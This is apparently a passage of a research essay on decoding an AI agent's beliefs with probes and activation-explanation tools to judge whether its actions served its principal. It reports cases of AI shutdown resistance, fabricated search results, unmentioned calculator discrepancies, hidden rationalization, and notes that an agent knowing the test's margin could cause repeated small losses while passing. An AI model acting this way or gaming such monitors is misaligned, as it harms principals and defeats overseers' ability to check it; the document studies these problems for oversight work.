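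### New wordings, topics and contexts

A probe for the server will eventually have to work on logs unlike those in its training data. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with probes for whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) reported an early case, the failures on negated statements described earlier.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that these failures depend on the layer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked negated statements well. On the original statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, so a researcher who tested only those would have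 no reason to prefer the middle layers.

Probes can also fail when the judgement is harder than the ones they were trained on. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country reached an AUROC of only 0.57 when there were five cities to count. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but the first probe used the wrong direction. A probe trained on cases where one log line reveals a server's fault might similarly fail when the agent has to combine several clues. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the best direction for the probe almost perpendicular to the original one. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though better with "and".

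Mishra and colleagues measured separately how several kinds of change in medical questions affected their probes. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the original textbook style. The average fell by about 0.10 when the questions were in the style of a patient, a clinical note or casual internet writing. Moving to new medical specialties lowered AUROC by only 0.03, but moving to two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Rewriting questions from the harder collection in the original format made no difference. By elimination, they suspect that the way its wrong answers were written caused the drop.

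For one model, the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. So a probe can still rank cases fairly well in a new style, even though the same output may mean "correct" in one style and "incorrect" in another.

Sometimes the problem may be in the model rather than the probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text so that the probes were not tested on an unfamiliar style. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like the models' training data, even for questions the model could answer correctly in their original form. They conclude that the model's own representation of truth had deteriorated. If so,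 an uncertain reading from a strangely formatted log may be accurate, because the agent may have lost track of the disk's condition. However, the probes read only the last token, so the information might have been elsewhere.

A model's beliefs about what other people believe seem particularly fragile. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2025), 12 models read short stories about people with true or false beliefs. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Probes classified statements about the pitcher as true or false almost perfectly, and changes to the prompt hardly affected this. They were less accurate at predicting whether Noor would believe a statement. Their accuracy fell further when the prompt also included ten random tokens, an irrelevant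 statement from another story, or a note that the question was about the end of the story, none of which affects what Noor believes.

This suggests that a probe for the state of the disk may be fairly robust, while one for what the agent thinks the company believes or wants may not be. The disk probe's robustness is uncertain, though, because probes reached 95% accuracy on what was true in the stories even with a model of only 70 million parameters, so they may have relied on very simple features of the text.

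### Ruling out shortcuts

Leask and Al Moubayed warn that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations even though they seem simple. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task, which checks for one version of this problem. They gave each word a fixed random label and tested whether a probe could learn the labels. A probe that can learn arbitrary labels may also be memorising the real task, so a good score on the real task is less informative.

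When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels of their stories, their probes did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a probe that can memorize its training labels very well would do poorly at predicting shuffled labels for new stories. The check also can't detect a shortcut that predicts the right answer.

It is better to look for the shortcut directly. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model watching a video had seen the evidence needed to answer a question. When all the "not yet" examples came from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. Taking examples from both before and after the evidence reduced this to 0.527, while the probes still reached AUROCs between 0.733 and 0.905 across all seven models. In natural videos, changing only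 the question reversed the probe's reading in 66.1% of pairs. For the server, researchers should check whether failing disks in the training sessions tend to have longer logs, and include enough long logs from healthy disks that log length no longer predicts failure.

### Lies and other social pressures

Truth probes can also fail when a model has a reason to say something false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as logical truths and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

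A probe trained on all the cases together did well on all of them. But steering along the direction shared by all the cases slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it. Training on as many different situations as possible may therefore produce a probe that transfers well but doesn't read the representation the model uses, which is the one the regret test needs.

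Further training of a model can also make a probe's reading stop tracking what its makers built it to track.

### Why the error rates are hard to measure

To check whether the test catches 95% of bad actions, researchers need examples of actions they know were bad by the agent's own beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believed and intended, which is what they are building the detector to find out.

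In one experiment, researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that a correct answer would help the user make a bioweapon, and asked for only a letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this.

Role-playing creates a similar ambiguity. Models often thought that the prompts in a popular honesty test were unlikely to come from real use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. A model that says false things in such a scenario may be writing fiction. Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. The researchers found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

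The last example is a problem for researchers who use false reports to give an agent false beliefs about a disk, because the agent may only play along with the report without believing it. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the scenario to see how the model's behaviour changes, but they don't think this settles every case. They also consider training models to deceive and relying on models' written reasoning, and conclude that each leaves much of the problem unsolved.

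The regret test requires researchers to know somewhat less than a deception detector does. They need to know only that, given the agent's beliefs, another action would have been better for the principal, not that the agent intended to mislead anyone. But they would still measure the test's error rates on staged cases, and those rates could be quite different in real use.

### Calibrating on similar decisions

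Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error of Mishra and colleagues' probes from 0.341 to 0.135, but the error remained above 0.05, their standard for good calibration, for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style.

For the server, researchers should calibrate on similar sessions with readings near 0.041. To estimate a frequency of about 4% with a standard error of 0.01, they would need nearly 400 labelled sessions, and even that error corresponds to about 1 unit of regret. If only 1 session in 50 gave a reading in the relevant range, they would need to run about 20,000 sessions to get that many. They would also need to repeat some of this work for decisions with other switch points. The labels would have to record the agent's belief, not just the state of the disk.

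### Using several probes

Suppose an investigator flags an action only if two probes both lead to a failing verdict. At the earlier rates, and if the probes' errors are independent, she would catch about 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flag 0.04% of the others. About 69% of her flags would be correct, up from 4.5% with one probe, but she would miss about twice as many bad actions.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the two probes' errors are independent. If the second probe repeated half of the first one's false flags, only about 8% of the joint flags would be correct. Probes trained on the same sessions with the same labels will probably share many of their errors. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) notes that even an ensemble of probes for detecting hallucinations (claims a model invents) did not generalise to new datasets. Independent errors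 would require training each probe on different sessions, labelled in a different way, so each extra probe would take a lot of work.

Disagreement between probes is still a useful warning. Jayabahu trained two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. An investigator can therefore infer little from agreement in ordinary sessions about whether the probes will agree in a suspicious one.

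Independent estimates can also remove the inflation caused by taking a maximum. The investigator uses one set of estimates to pick the best-looking action and a second set to compare it with the action the agent chose. If all ten actions are equally good, the estimated regret averages zero, as it should. But she needs twice as many estimates, and she will understate the regret whenever the first set picks the wrong action.

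### Error bars and a required margin

The investigator should also report a range for the regret. If the probe returns 0.06 and its log-odds errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a rough 90% range for the agent's credence is 0.027 to 0.127. The regret of upgrading then lies between zero and about 8.4, so reporting only the single figure of 1.9 would greatly overstate the precision. Reporting ranges will leave many cases without a clear verdict. The range also covers only the errors she has measured, and it will be much too narrow if the probe is tracking something other than the agent's credence.

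Finally, she can set a higher tolerance, so that she fails an action only when its regret exceeds some margin. With the same probe errors, a margin of 1 has the following effect on agents that upgrade.

| Agent's credence | Real regret | Fails with no margin | Fails with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 26% | 13% |
| 0.06 | 1.88 | 79% | 63% |

The margin halves the number of blameless agents that fail, but it also lets more agents with real regret pass. This is often worthwhile when bad actions are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is bad, and a larger margin reduces the share of acceptable actions wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.1% and the share of bad actions caught from 95% to 70%. About 41% of flags would then be correct, up from 4.5%. However, an agent that knew the margin could repeatedly cause its principal losses just small enough to pass the test.

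## What can be concluded when only some beliefs are decoded

Even perfect probes would not always determine the verdict, because researchers decode only a few of an agent's many beliefs. The server example so far assumes that the agent was sure there was no other copy of the data. Suppose instead that there might be one. If the disk is failing and a copy exists, upgrading without a backup is worth −10 to the company instead of −90, because no data is lost, though someone has to restore it.

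Let *q* be the agent's credence that a copy exists if the disk is failing. With a credence of 0.10 that the disk is failing, the agent expects upgrading to be worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [*q* × (−10) + (1 − *q*) × (−90)] = 8*q*.

Backing up is still worth 5.8, so upgrading is best only if *q* is above 0.725. A perfect probe for the state of the disk returns 0.10 whatever *q* is. An investigator who has only that reading, and doesn't consider that a copy might exist, will calculate a regret of 5.8 even if the agent was nearly certain that the data were safe.

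### Why two separate readings are not enough

Suppose she trains a second perfect probe, for "a copy exists", and it returns 0.5. She still doesn't know *q*, because the agent's credence that a copy exists given that the disk is failing may be very different from its overall credence. The agent might think that any copy would be lost with the disk because it is stored there, much as PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its live data. Or it might think that a monitoring tool copies the data whenever a disk shows errors. The two probes could return 0.10 and 0.5 in either case.

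| | No usable copy if the disk is failing | Copy independent of the disk | Always a copy if the disk is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing, copy | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Failing, no copy | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Healthy, copy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Healthy, no copy | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| *q* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected utility of upgrading | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Regret of upgrading | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

The middle column, in which the agent fails with a regret of 1.8, multiplies the two credences. That is correct only if the agent treats the disk and the copy as independent, and neither reading is evidence that it does.

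As the number of propositions grows, separate probes quickly fall further short of capturing a full belief about them. Ten propositions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, so a full belief about them takes 1,023 numbers, and ten separate probes supply only ten. Most of the missing numbers won't matter to any particular decision, but some might.

In this case the investigator needs only one more number. She could train a probe for "the disk is failing and a copy exists". If the probe read 0.08, *q* would be 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, and upgrading would pass. She could also duplicate the session, give the agent in the duplicate clear evidence that the disk is failing, and then read its belief that a copy exists. That reading equals *q* if the agent updates its beliefs as probability theory requires and the new evidence bears only on the disk.

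### Three possible verdicts

When she can't get the missing number, she can test the action against every belief compatible with the ones she has decoded. The action passes if it is best under all of them and fails if it is best under none. Otherwise the verdict is undetermined. With a credence of 0.10 that the disk is failing, the verdict on upgrading depends on the second reading as follows.

| Decoded credence that a copy exists | Possible values of *q* | Regret of upgrading | Verdict |
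|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 to 5.8 | Fail |
| 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5.8 | Undetermined |
| 0.98 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 | Pass |

So two separate readings are sometimes enough to determine the verdict. In the last row, the agent's credence that there is no copy is only 0.02, so at least 0.08 of its 0.10 credence in a failing disk must go to cases where a copy exists. But the verdict is undetermined for every reading between about 0.07 and 0.97.

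Representing a belief by a set of probability functions is an established idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) calls an option E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one permissible probability. An action therefore fails the three-way test exactly when it is not E-admissible under the set of compatible beliefs.

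Levi stresses that such a set can represent two very different situations. In what he calls imprecise probability, the agent has a definite belief *q* that nobody has fully identified. The verdict is then undetermined only because the investigator does not know *q*, and more decoding could resolve it. In what he calls indeterminate probability, the agent has deliberately declined to settle on one belief. If its belief about the copy is indeterminate between 0 and 1, there is no *q* to find, and on Levi's view expected utility rules out neither upgrading nor backing up.

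A third possibility is that the agent never thought about a copy. Expecting one then can't have been its reason for upgrading, so the original calculation, which gives a regret of 5.8, probably describes its decision better than a set of beliefs about a copy would.

If the agent does have one definite belief, several choices can together show a failure even when the verdict on each is undetermined. The encyclopedia describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which is best only if they think blue is less likely than red. Many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which is best only if they think blue is more likely than red. No single belief makes both choices best. An investigator should therefore look for other choices that depend on the same missing number. If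 one choice is best only when *q* is above 0.725 and another only when it is below 0.5, at least one was not best, though she may not know which.

### Calculating the range of regret

Let *B* be the set of compatible beliefs. The largest and smallest possible regrets of an action *a* are

largest *R*(*a*) = max over *b* in *B* of [max over *a*′ of E_b[*U*(*a*′)] − E_b[*U*(*a*)]],

smallest *R*(*a*) = min over *b* in *B* of [max over *a*′ of E_b[*U*(*a*′)] − E_b[*U*(*a*)]].

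The action passes if the largest regret is zero and fails if the smallest is above zero. If she allows a tolerance, she compares both figures with it instead of with zero.

A computer can find these bounds by linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For the server with a possible copy, the probabilities of the four states can't be negative and must add up to 1. Those of the two failing states must add up to 0.10, and those of the two states with a copy must add up to 0.5. Finding the largest regret takes one linear program for each alternative action, and finding the smallest takes one program that includes all the alternatives. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) reports that finding all the E-admissible options among *n* takes *n* linear programs, so the calculation stays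 manageable even with many actions.

The smallest regret is easy to get wrong if an option is compared with only one alternative at a time. In an example of Levi's, one gamble wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second does the reverse, and a third option pays nothing. The credence in the hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1. The third option is better than the first gamble at credences below 0.45 and better than the second at credences above 0.55, so neither gamble beats it at every credence. But at every credence at least one of them beats it, by $5 or more in expected value. The third option's smallest regret is therefore $5, and it fails the test. An investigator who compared it with each gamble separately would have called the verdict undetermined.

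Checking only the most extreme beliefs is also unsafe. Levi's second version reduces each win to $45 and raises each loss to $55. The option that pays nothing now has a regret of $45 at credences of 0 and 1, but it is the best option at credences between 0.45 and 0.55.

She also needs to keep the whole set of beliefs, not just a range for each state. In the server example, the credence that the disk is failing and a copy exists could be anything from 0 to 0.10, and so could the credence that it is failing and no copy exists. The two must add up to 0.10, so the least upgrading could be worth is 0. If she kept only the ranges, she could set both credences to 0.10 and wrongly conclude that upgrading could be worth as little as −1.

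Decoding more of an AI's beliefs narrows the set of actions that could be best. Troffaes considers six bets on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of them are best for some probability in that range. If the range were narrowed to 0.45 to 0.60, only one would be. One of the bets that are never best in the wider range pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and a rule that maximises the worst expected payoff would choose it. An agent with an indeterminate belief might reasonably follow that rule, and it would fail the test. But for some probability in the range, this bet's expected payoff is only 0.05 below that of the best bet, so a small tolerance would prevent the failure.

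### When the missing distinction is the one that matters

High average accuracy can hide a gap of this kind. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, read about 4,000 artificial sessions in which someone logs in and out of an account. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. The third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count the failures to know the account is locked.

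A linear probe on the model's activations identified the session's state, out of six possibilities, 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a predictor that used only the words of the transcript. Where the same events in a different order would have led to a different state, the probe was right 80.8% of the time. No method that ignored the order could have exceeded 60.4%, so the activations contained information about the sequence of events. But in these cases, when the probe had to distinguish two failed logins from a lockout, it was right only 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Stating the rules in the prompt raised this to only 56%.

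Suppose an agent in such a session tries to log in again, which is allowed after two failures but breaks the rules after a lockout. The verdict depends on which of these two states the agent believed it was in. The probe can't tell them apart, and its accuracy on the other states doesn't help. If the investigator knows only that the agent thought it was in one of the two, the agent's credence in a lockout could be anything from 0 to 1, so the investigator can't reach a verdict.

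The probe's confidence scores did not reveal this, because they were 79% to 93% even when it was wrong. To find out whether the model had miscounted or the probe was guessing, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had a definite but wrong count, the two probes should usually have read the same wrong state. They agreed on only 34% of the cases in which the original probe had confused the two states, which suggests that the probes were guessing. This check takes little work, and an investigator could use it to decide which readings to treat as undecoded.

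The probe was also more likely to output "locked" the longer a session continued without incident. When there had been two failures, its accuracy fell from 82% just after a failed login to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns. The experimenters think the model drifts towards believing the account is locked. However, if the activations contain no count for the probe to detect, it may fall back on whatever is most common in its training data, and long quiet stretches may be more common after a lockout.

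They also conclude that the model does not store the count, but the failure of a linear probe can't show that. The model only read the sessions, so we don't know how it would have acted.

### Finding beliefs nobody thought to look for

In the login experiment, the researchers at least knew which distinction to test. A greater danger is that an investigator never thinks of the belief that explains the action, because a probe detects only the beliefs it was trained to detect.

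*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool, developed at Anthropic, that doesn't need a question in advance. The researchers train two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn an activation vector into a description of at most a few hundred words, and the second learns to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. The first copy gets more reward when the reconstruction is better. This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the researchers begin by training both copies on summaries written by another language model.

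The researchers used the tool on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply, as though the model took the user to be a native speaker. The mentions began before the word "vodka", the obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". These findings led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Few investigators would have thought to train a probe for the user's supposed native language.

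In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been told to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. An investigator who had decoded only the model's belief about the calculator's output would have missed its belief about the right answer.

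Bazzani and Mossing (2026) show in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the descriptions can contain information a model doesn't give when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. Some of this information may have come from inferences by the model that writes the descriptions rather than from the activations, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the most worrying possibility.

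### False and missing claims

The descriptions contain many false claims. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text, so we don't know whether these patterns hold for claims about what the model believes.

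A false detail could easily reverse the verdict on the server. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions could distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims. The paper attributes this to the training, which rewards whatever distinguishes one activation from another and need not distinguish true from false accounts of the same one. "The agent thinks a copy exists" and "the agent thinks no copy exists" differ by a single claim, so an investigator shouldn't rely on a description to determine which is right.

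More training may not reduce false claims in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions gained unsupported details even as they became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training on the range of activations that fit a description, which limited the growth of unsupported details in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing instead had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague.

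A belief can also be missing from the descriptions even though the model holds it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was tested for whether it would resort to blackmail, suspicion of a test appeared more often in its responses than in the descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Bazzani and Mossing give three general reasons why information might not appear: the activations may not contain it, including it may not improve the reconstruction, or the tool may not yet have learned to report it. So if the descriptions never mention a copy of the data, the investigator can't conclude that the agent had no belief about one.

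The descriptions also don't provide credences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that finding awareness of being tested in 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model has a 20% credence that it is being tested. The tool may give the investigator reason to look for a belief about a copy, but she would still need another method to estimate *q*.

### Do the descriptions help explain behaviour?

*Would this change your answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tools help predict what a model will do. Its system, CHIVE, has one language model look for unexpected behaviour in another and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

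The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials it could use one of three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two models under study and when models from other companies made the predictions. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop the autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

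The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoders' descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This is a problem for the regret test, which requires a belief that influenced the choice. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have attempted the bypass without that belief, and a description of its activations is limited evidence for that.

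The test did not fully measure the ability to find beliefs, because the predictor was told which edit to consider. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and beliefs behind more sophisticated behaviour may be easier to detect. But Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which an explanation had been drawn from the autoencoders' output, including the Russian reply and the calculator. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. The investigator should therefore begin by asking several language models what the agent might have believed, which takes little effort, and then check whether the autoencoder adds anything to their list.

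She can then test the candidates by editing the session, as CHIVE does. If deleting a mention of a nightly copy usually leads the agent to make a backup first, she has reason to find out how strongly the agent believed that the copy existed.

### Choosing what to decode next

The investigator can't decode every belief on her list, so she should start with those that could change the verdict. Suppose the list contains two beliefs, that a copy of the data exists and that the company has a deadline tonight. If the disk is healthy and there is a deadline, backing up first is worth 2 instead of 6. Let *d* be the agent's credence that there is a deadline, given that the disk is healthy, and leave the other utilities unchanged. Backing up is then worth 5.8 − 3.6*d*, and upgrading is still worth 8*q*.

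If the agent was sure there was no copy, upgrading has a regret of at least 2.2, even if the agent was certain of the deadline. Belief in the deadline therefore can't excuse upgrading by itself, but belief in a copy can. So the investigator should decode *q* first and use the result to determine whether she also needs *d*.

| Decoded *q* | Upgrade now | Back up first | Verdict on upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
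| 0.9 | 7.2 | 2.2 to 5.8 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 | Undetermined, so decode *d* |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 to 5.8 | Fail |

Among the readings that could change the verdict, she should prefer those that are easy to take and likely to settle it. A belief that can't change the verdict by itself may still change it in combination with another, as the deadline does when *q* is 0.5, so she should not discard it too early.

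She can never be sure that her list of beliefs is complete, but she can work out how much the missing beliefs would have to matter for the agent's action to be best. If the agent upgrades with a regret of 5.8, the missing beliefs would have to improve upgrading by at least 5.8 compared with backing up, and a belief that a copy probably exists would be enough. If the agent's credence that the disk is failing was 0.50, the regret is 45, and even certainty that a copy existed would reduce it only to 5, so upgrading would still be worse than backing up.

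## What passing or failing says about the model's motive

If the investigator has every input she needs and the regret figure is correct, she knows whether, by the agent's own beliefs, another action would have been better for the company. But she doesn't know why the agent chose as it did, because quite different agents can produce the same figure. Okcu and colleagues likewise concede that the belief-action gap does not by itself identify the cause of each failure.

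### Four ways to fail

The agent that upgrades the server without a backup when its credence that the disk is failing is 0.10 has a regret of 5.8. It may want to protect the data but decide badly.

The model may also have misread what the company wants, if the regret is calculated from the company's actual utility. In a test designed by Palisade Research, models working on mathematics problems sometimes disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looks like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

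A third possibility is that the agent obeyed a rule. If company policy forbids writing to the backup storage during office hours, the investigator should probably not have counted a backup as available. The case is harder to judge when the rule comes from training. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the causes of bad behaviour, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after someone had planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real results. This looked like deception, but the model had apparently taken the claims for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* has a milder example from customer service, in which a benchmark scored caution as an error. When the correct next step was a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead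 16.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% to 7.0% for four other models.

Finally, the agent may have a rival aim, such as finishing quickly, and may give it only partial weight. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists a trade-off among several goals as one reason an agent that intends some result may not take the best route to it. Suppose an agent gives 60% weight to the company's utility and 40% to its own utility, which is 10 for upgrading and 6 for backing up, whatever the state of the disk. The agent will upgrade at any credence below about 0.068, but upgrading is best for the company only below 0.041. The agent therefore fails the test only between those two credences, where its regret is at most 2.7, so a generous tolerance would hide much of the evidence of its rival aim.

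### Working out the best action and taking another

Weak decision-making does occur in practice. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. A good player tries unfamiliar buttons as well as pressing the ones that have given high rewards. A standard method, UCB, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. Untried buttons have an infinite score, so the player tries all of them first.

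The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to maximise its total reward, write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. In 87% of its calculations, it identified the button with the highest score. Yet even after correct calculations, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the second figure.)

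This behaviour could come from a model that knows what to do and doesn't do it, or from one that wants only the largest reward from its next press. In another experiment, the researchers made the models try every button at the start, and the 27B model then came close to UCB's performance. They take this as evidence that the model can choose well if it has enough information. But once every button has been tried, the best button for the next press is usually a good choice for the rest of the game too, so a short-sighted agent would also have improved. Announcing that the next press earns nothing would be a more informative test, because an agent that cared only about immediate reward would then have no reason to return to its favourite button.

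Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of their own reasoning and choices. Both models then lost less reward relative to the best policy. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried fewer of them after 10,000 updates but 12 percentage points more after 30,000. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the 27B model, which did not receive this training.

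*PaperGuide* (2026) provides a small direct test. It trained a 7B model to read scientific papers more efficiently, then gave it a three-button version of the same problem. After a correct calculation, the trained model chose the right button 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for an untrained Qwen model of the same size. But both models calculated correctly in fewer than 17% of steps.

Reasoning before acting can help much more. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that a task needed an external tool with whether they called one. On tasks that all needed a tool, Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly, by 42.6 percentage points. For the version that reasons first, the difference was 2.0 points.

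Some reports of such gaps are less convincing. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B could separate hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 points, but an AUROC is not a detection rate, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning.

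The best evidence of weak decision-making comes from *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, which mostly tested models that pick an action in a single pass without writing any reasoning. In one experiment, each case contained a log of events and four rules, and the model had to apply the first rule whose condition held. One commercial model, JEV, answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly and always chose the right action when given only those facts. Given the full log, it chose the right action 79.1% of the time. When the researchers added JEV's own answers about the facts to the log, its accuracy rose to 96.8%.

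An investigator can try the same remedy on an agent that fails the regret test by giving a fresh copy of the session a short summary of what the agent already believes. A weak decision-maker should then do better, while an agent that doesn't care about the data has learned nothing new and so has no reason to act differently. But the remedy won't help every weak agent, and a summary that mentions the data may alert an agent with something to hide.

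### Passing for the wrong reasons

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a misaligned system may cause no harm. Such a system may also pass the regret test. For example, an agent that cares only about speed will upgrade when its credence is 0.02, and upgrading is then also best for the company.

An agent can also pass because training has distorted its beliefs. Suppose training rewarded fast upgrades, and now, whenever an upgrade is waiting, the agent's credence that the disk is failing is 0.01. Given the same log with no upgrade waiting, its credence would be 0.10. At 0.01, upgrading is the best action, so the agent passes. It may want to protect the data, but the company will lose data as often as if the agent didn't care about protecting it.

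Some evidence suggests that training can distort a model's reasoning in this way. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that models argued more and more for the kind of option that training rewarded, even against written rules they had been given. This finding is about the models' arguments, and it is unclear how much their beliefs also changed.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a similar effect by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Models sometimes switched to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes applied to the activations before any reasoning predicted this behavior about as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. An investigator could use such a probe to detect when a model settled on its answer before reasoning toward it.

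She can also check directly for a distorted belief by decoding the agent's credence as it reads the same log with and without an upgrade waiting. A waiting upgrade is not evidence about the disk, so the credence should stay the same. If it falls from 0.10 to 0.01 when an upgrade is waiting, she should report the regret at both credences.

### Choosing cases where the aims part

To distinguish a weak decision-maker from an agent with a rival aim, the investigator needs to name the rival aim and work out which actions would best serve it. She then looks for cases where, given the decoded beliefs, the best action for the rival aim differs from the one with the highest expected utility for the company, and matches them with cases where the two are the same. If the rival aim is speed, three versions of the server decision are useful.

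| Credence that the disk is failing | Faster option | Best for the company | Best for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Upgrade now | Back up first | Upgrade now |
| 0.02 | Upgrade now | Upgrade now | Upgrade now |
| 0.10 | Back up first | Back up first | Back up first |

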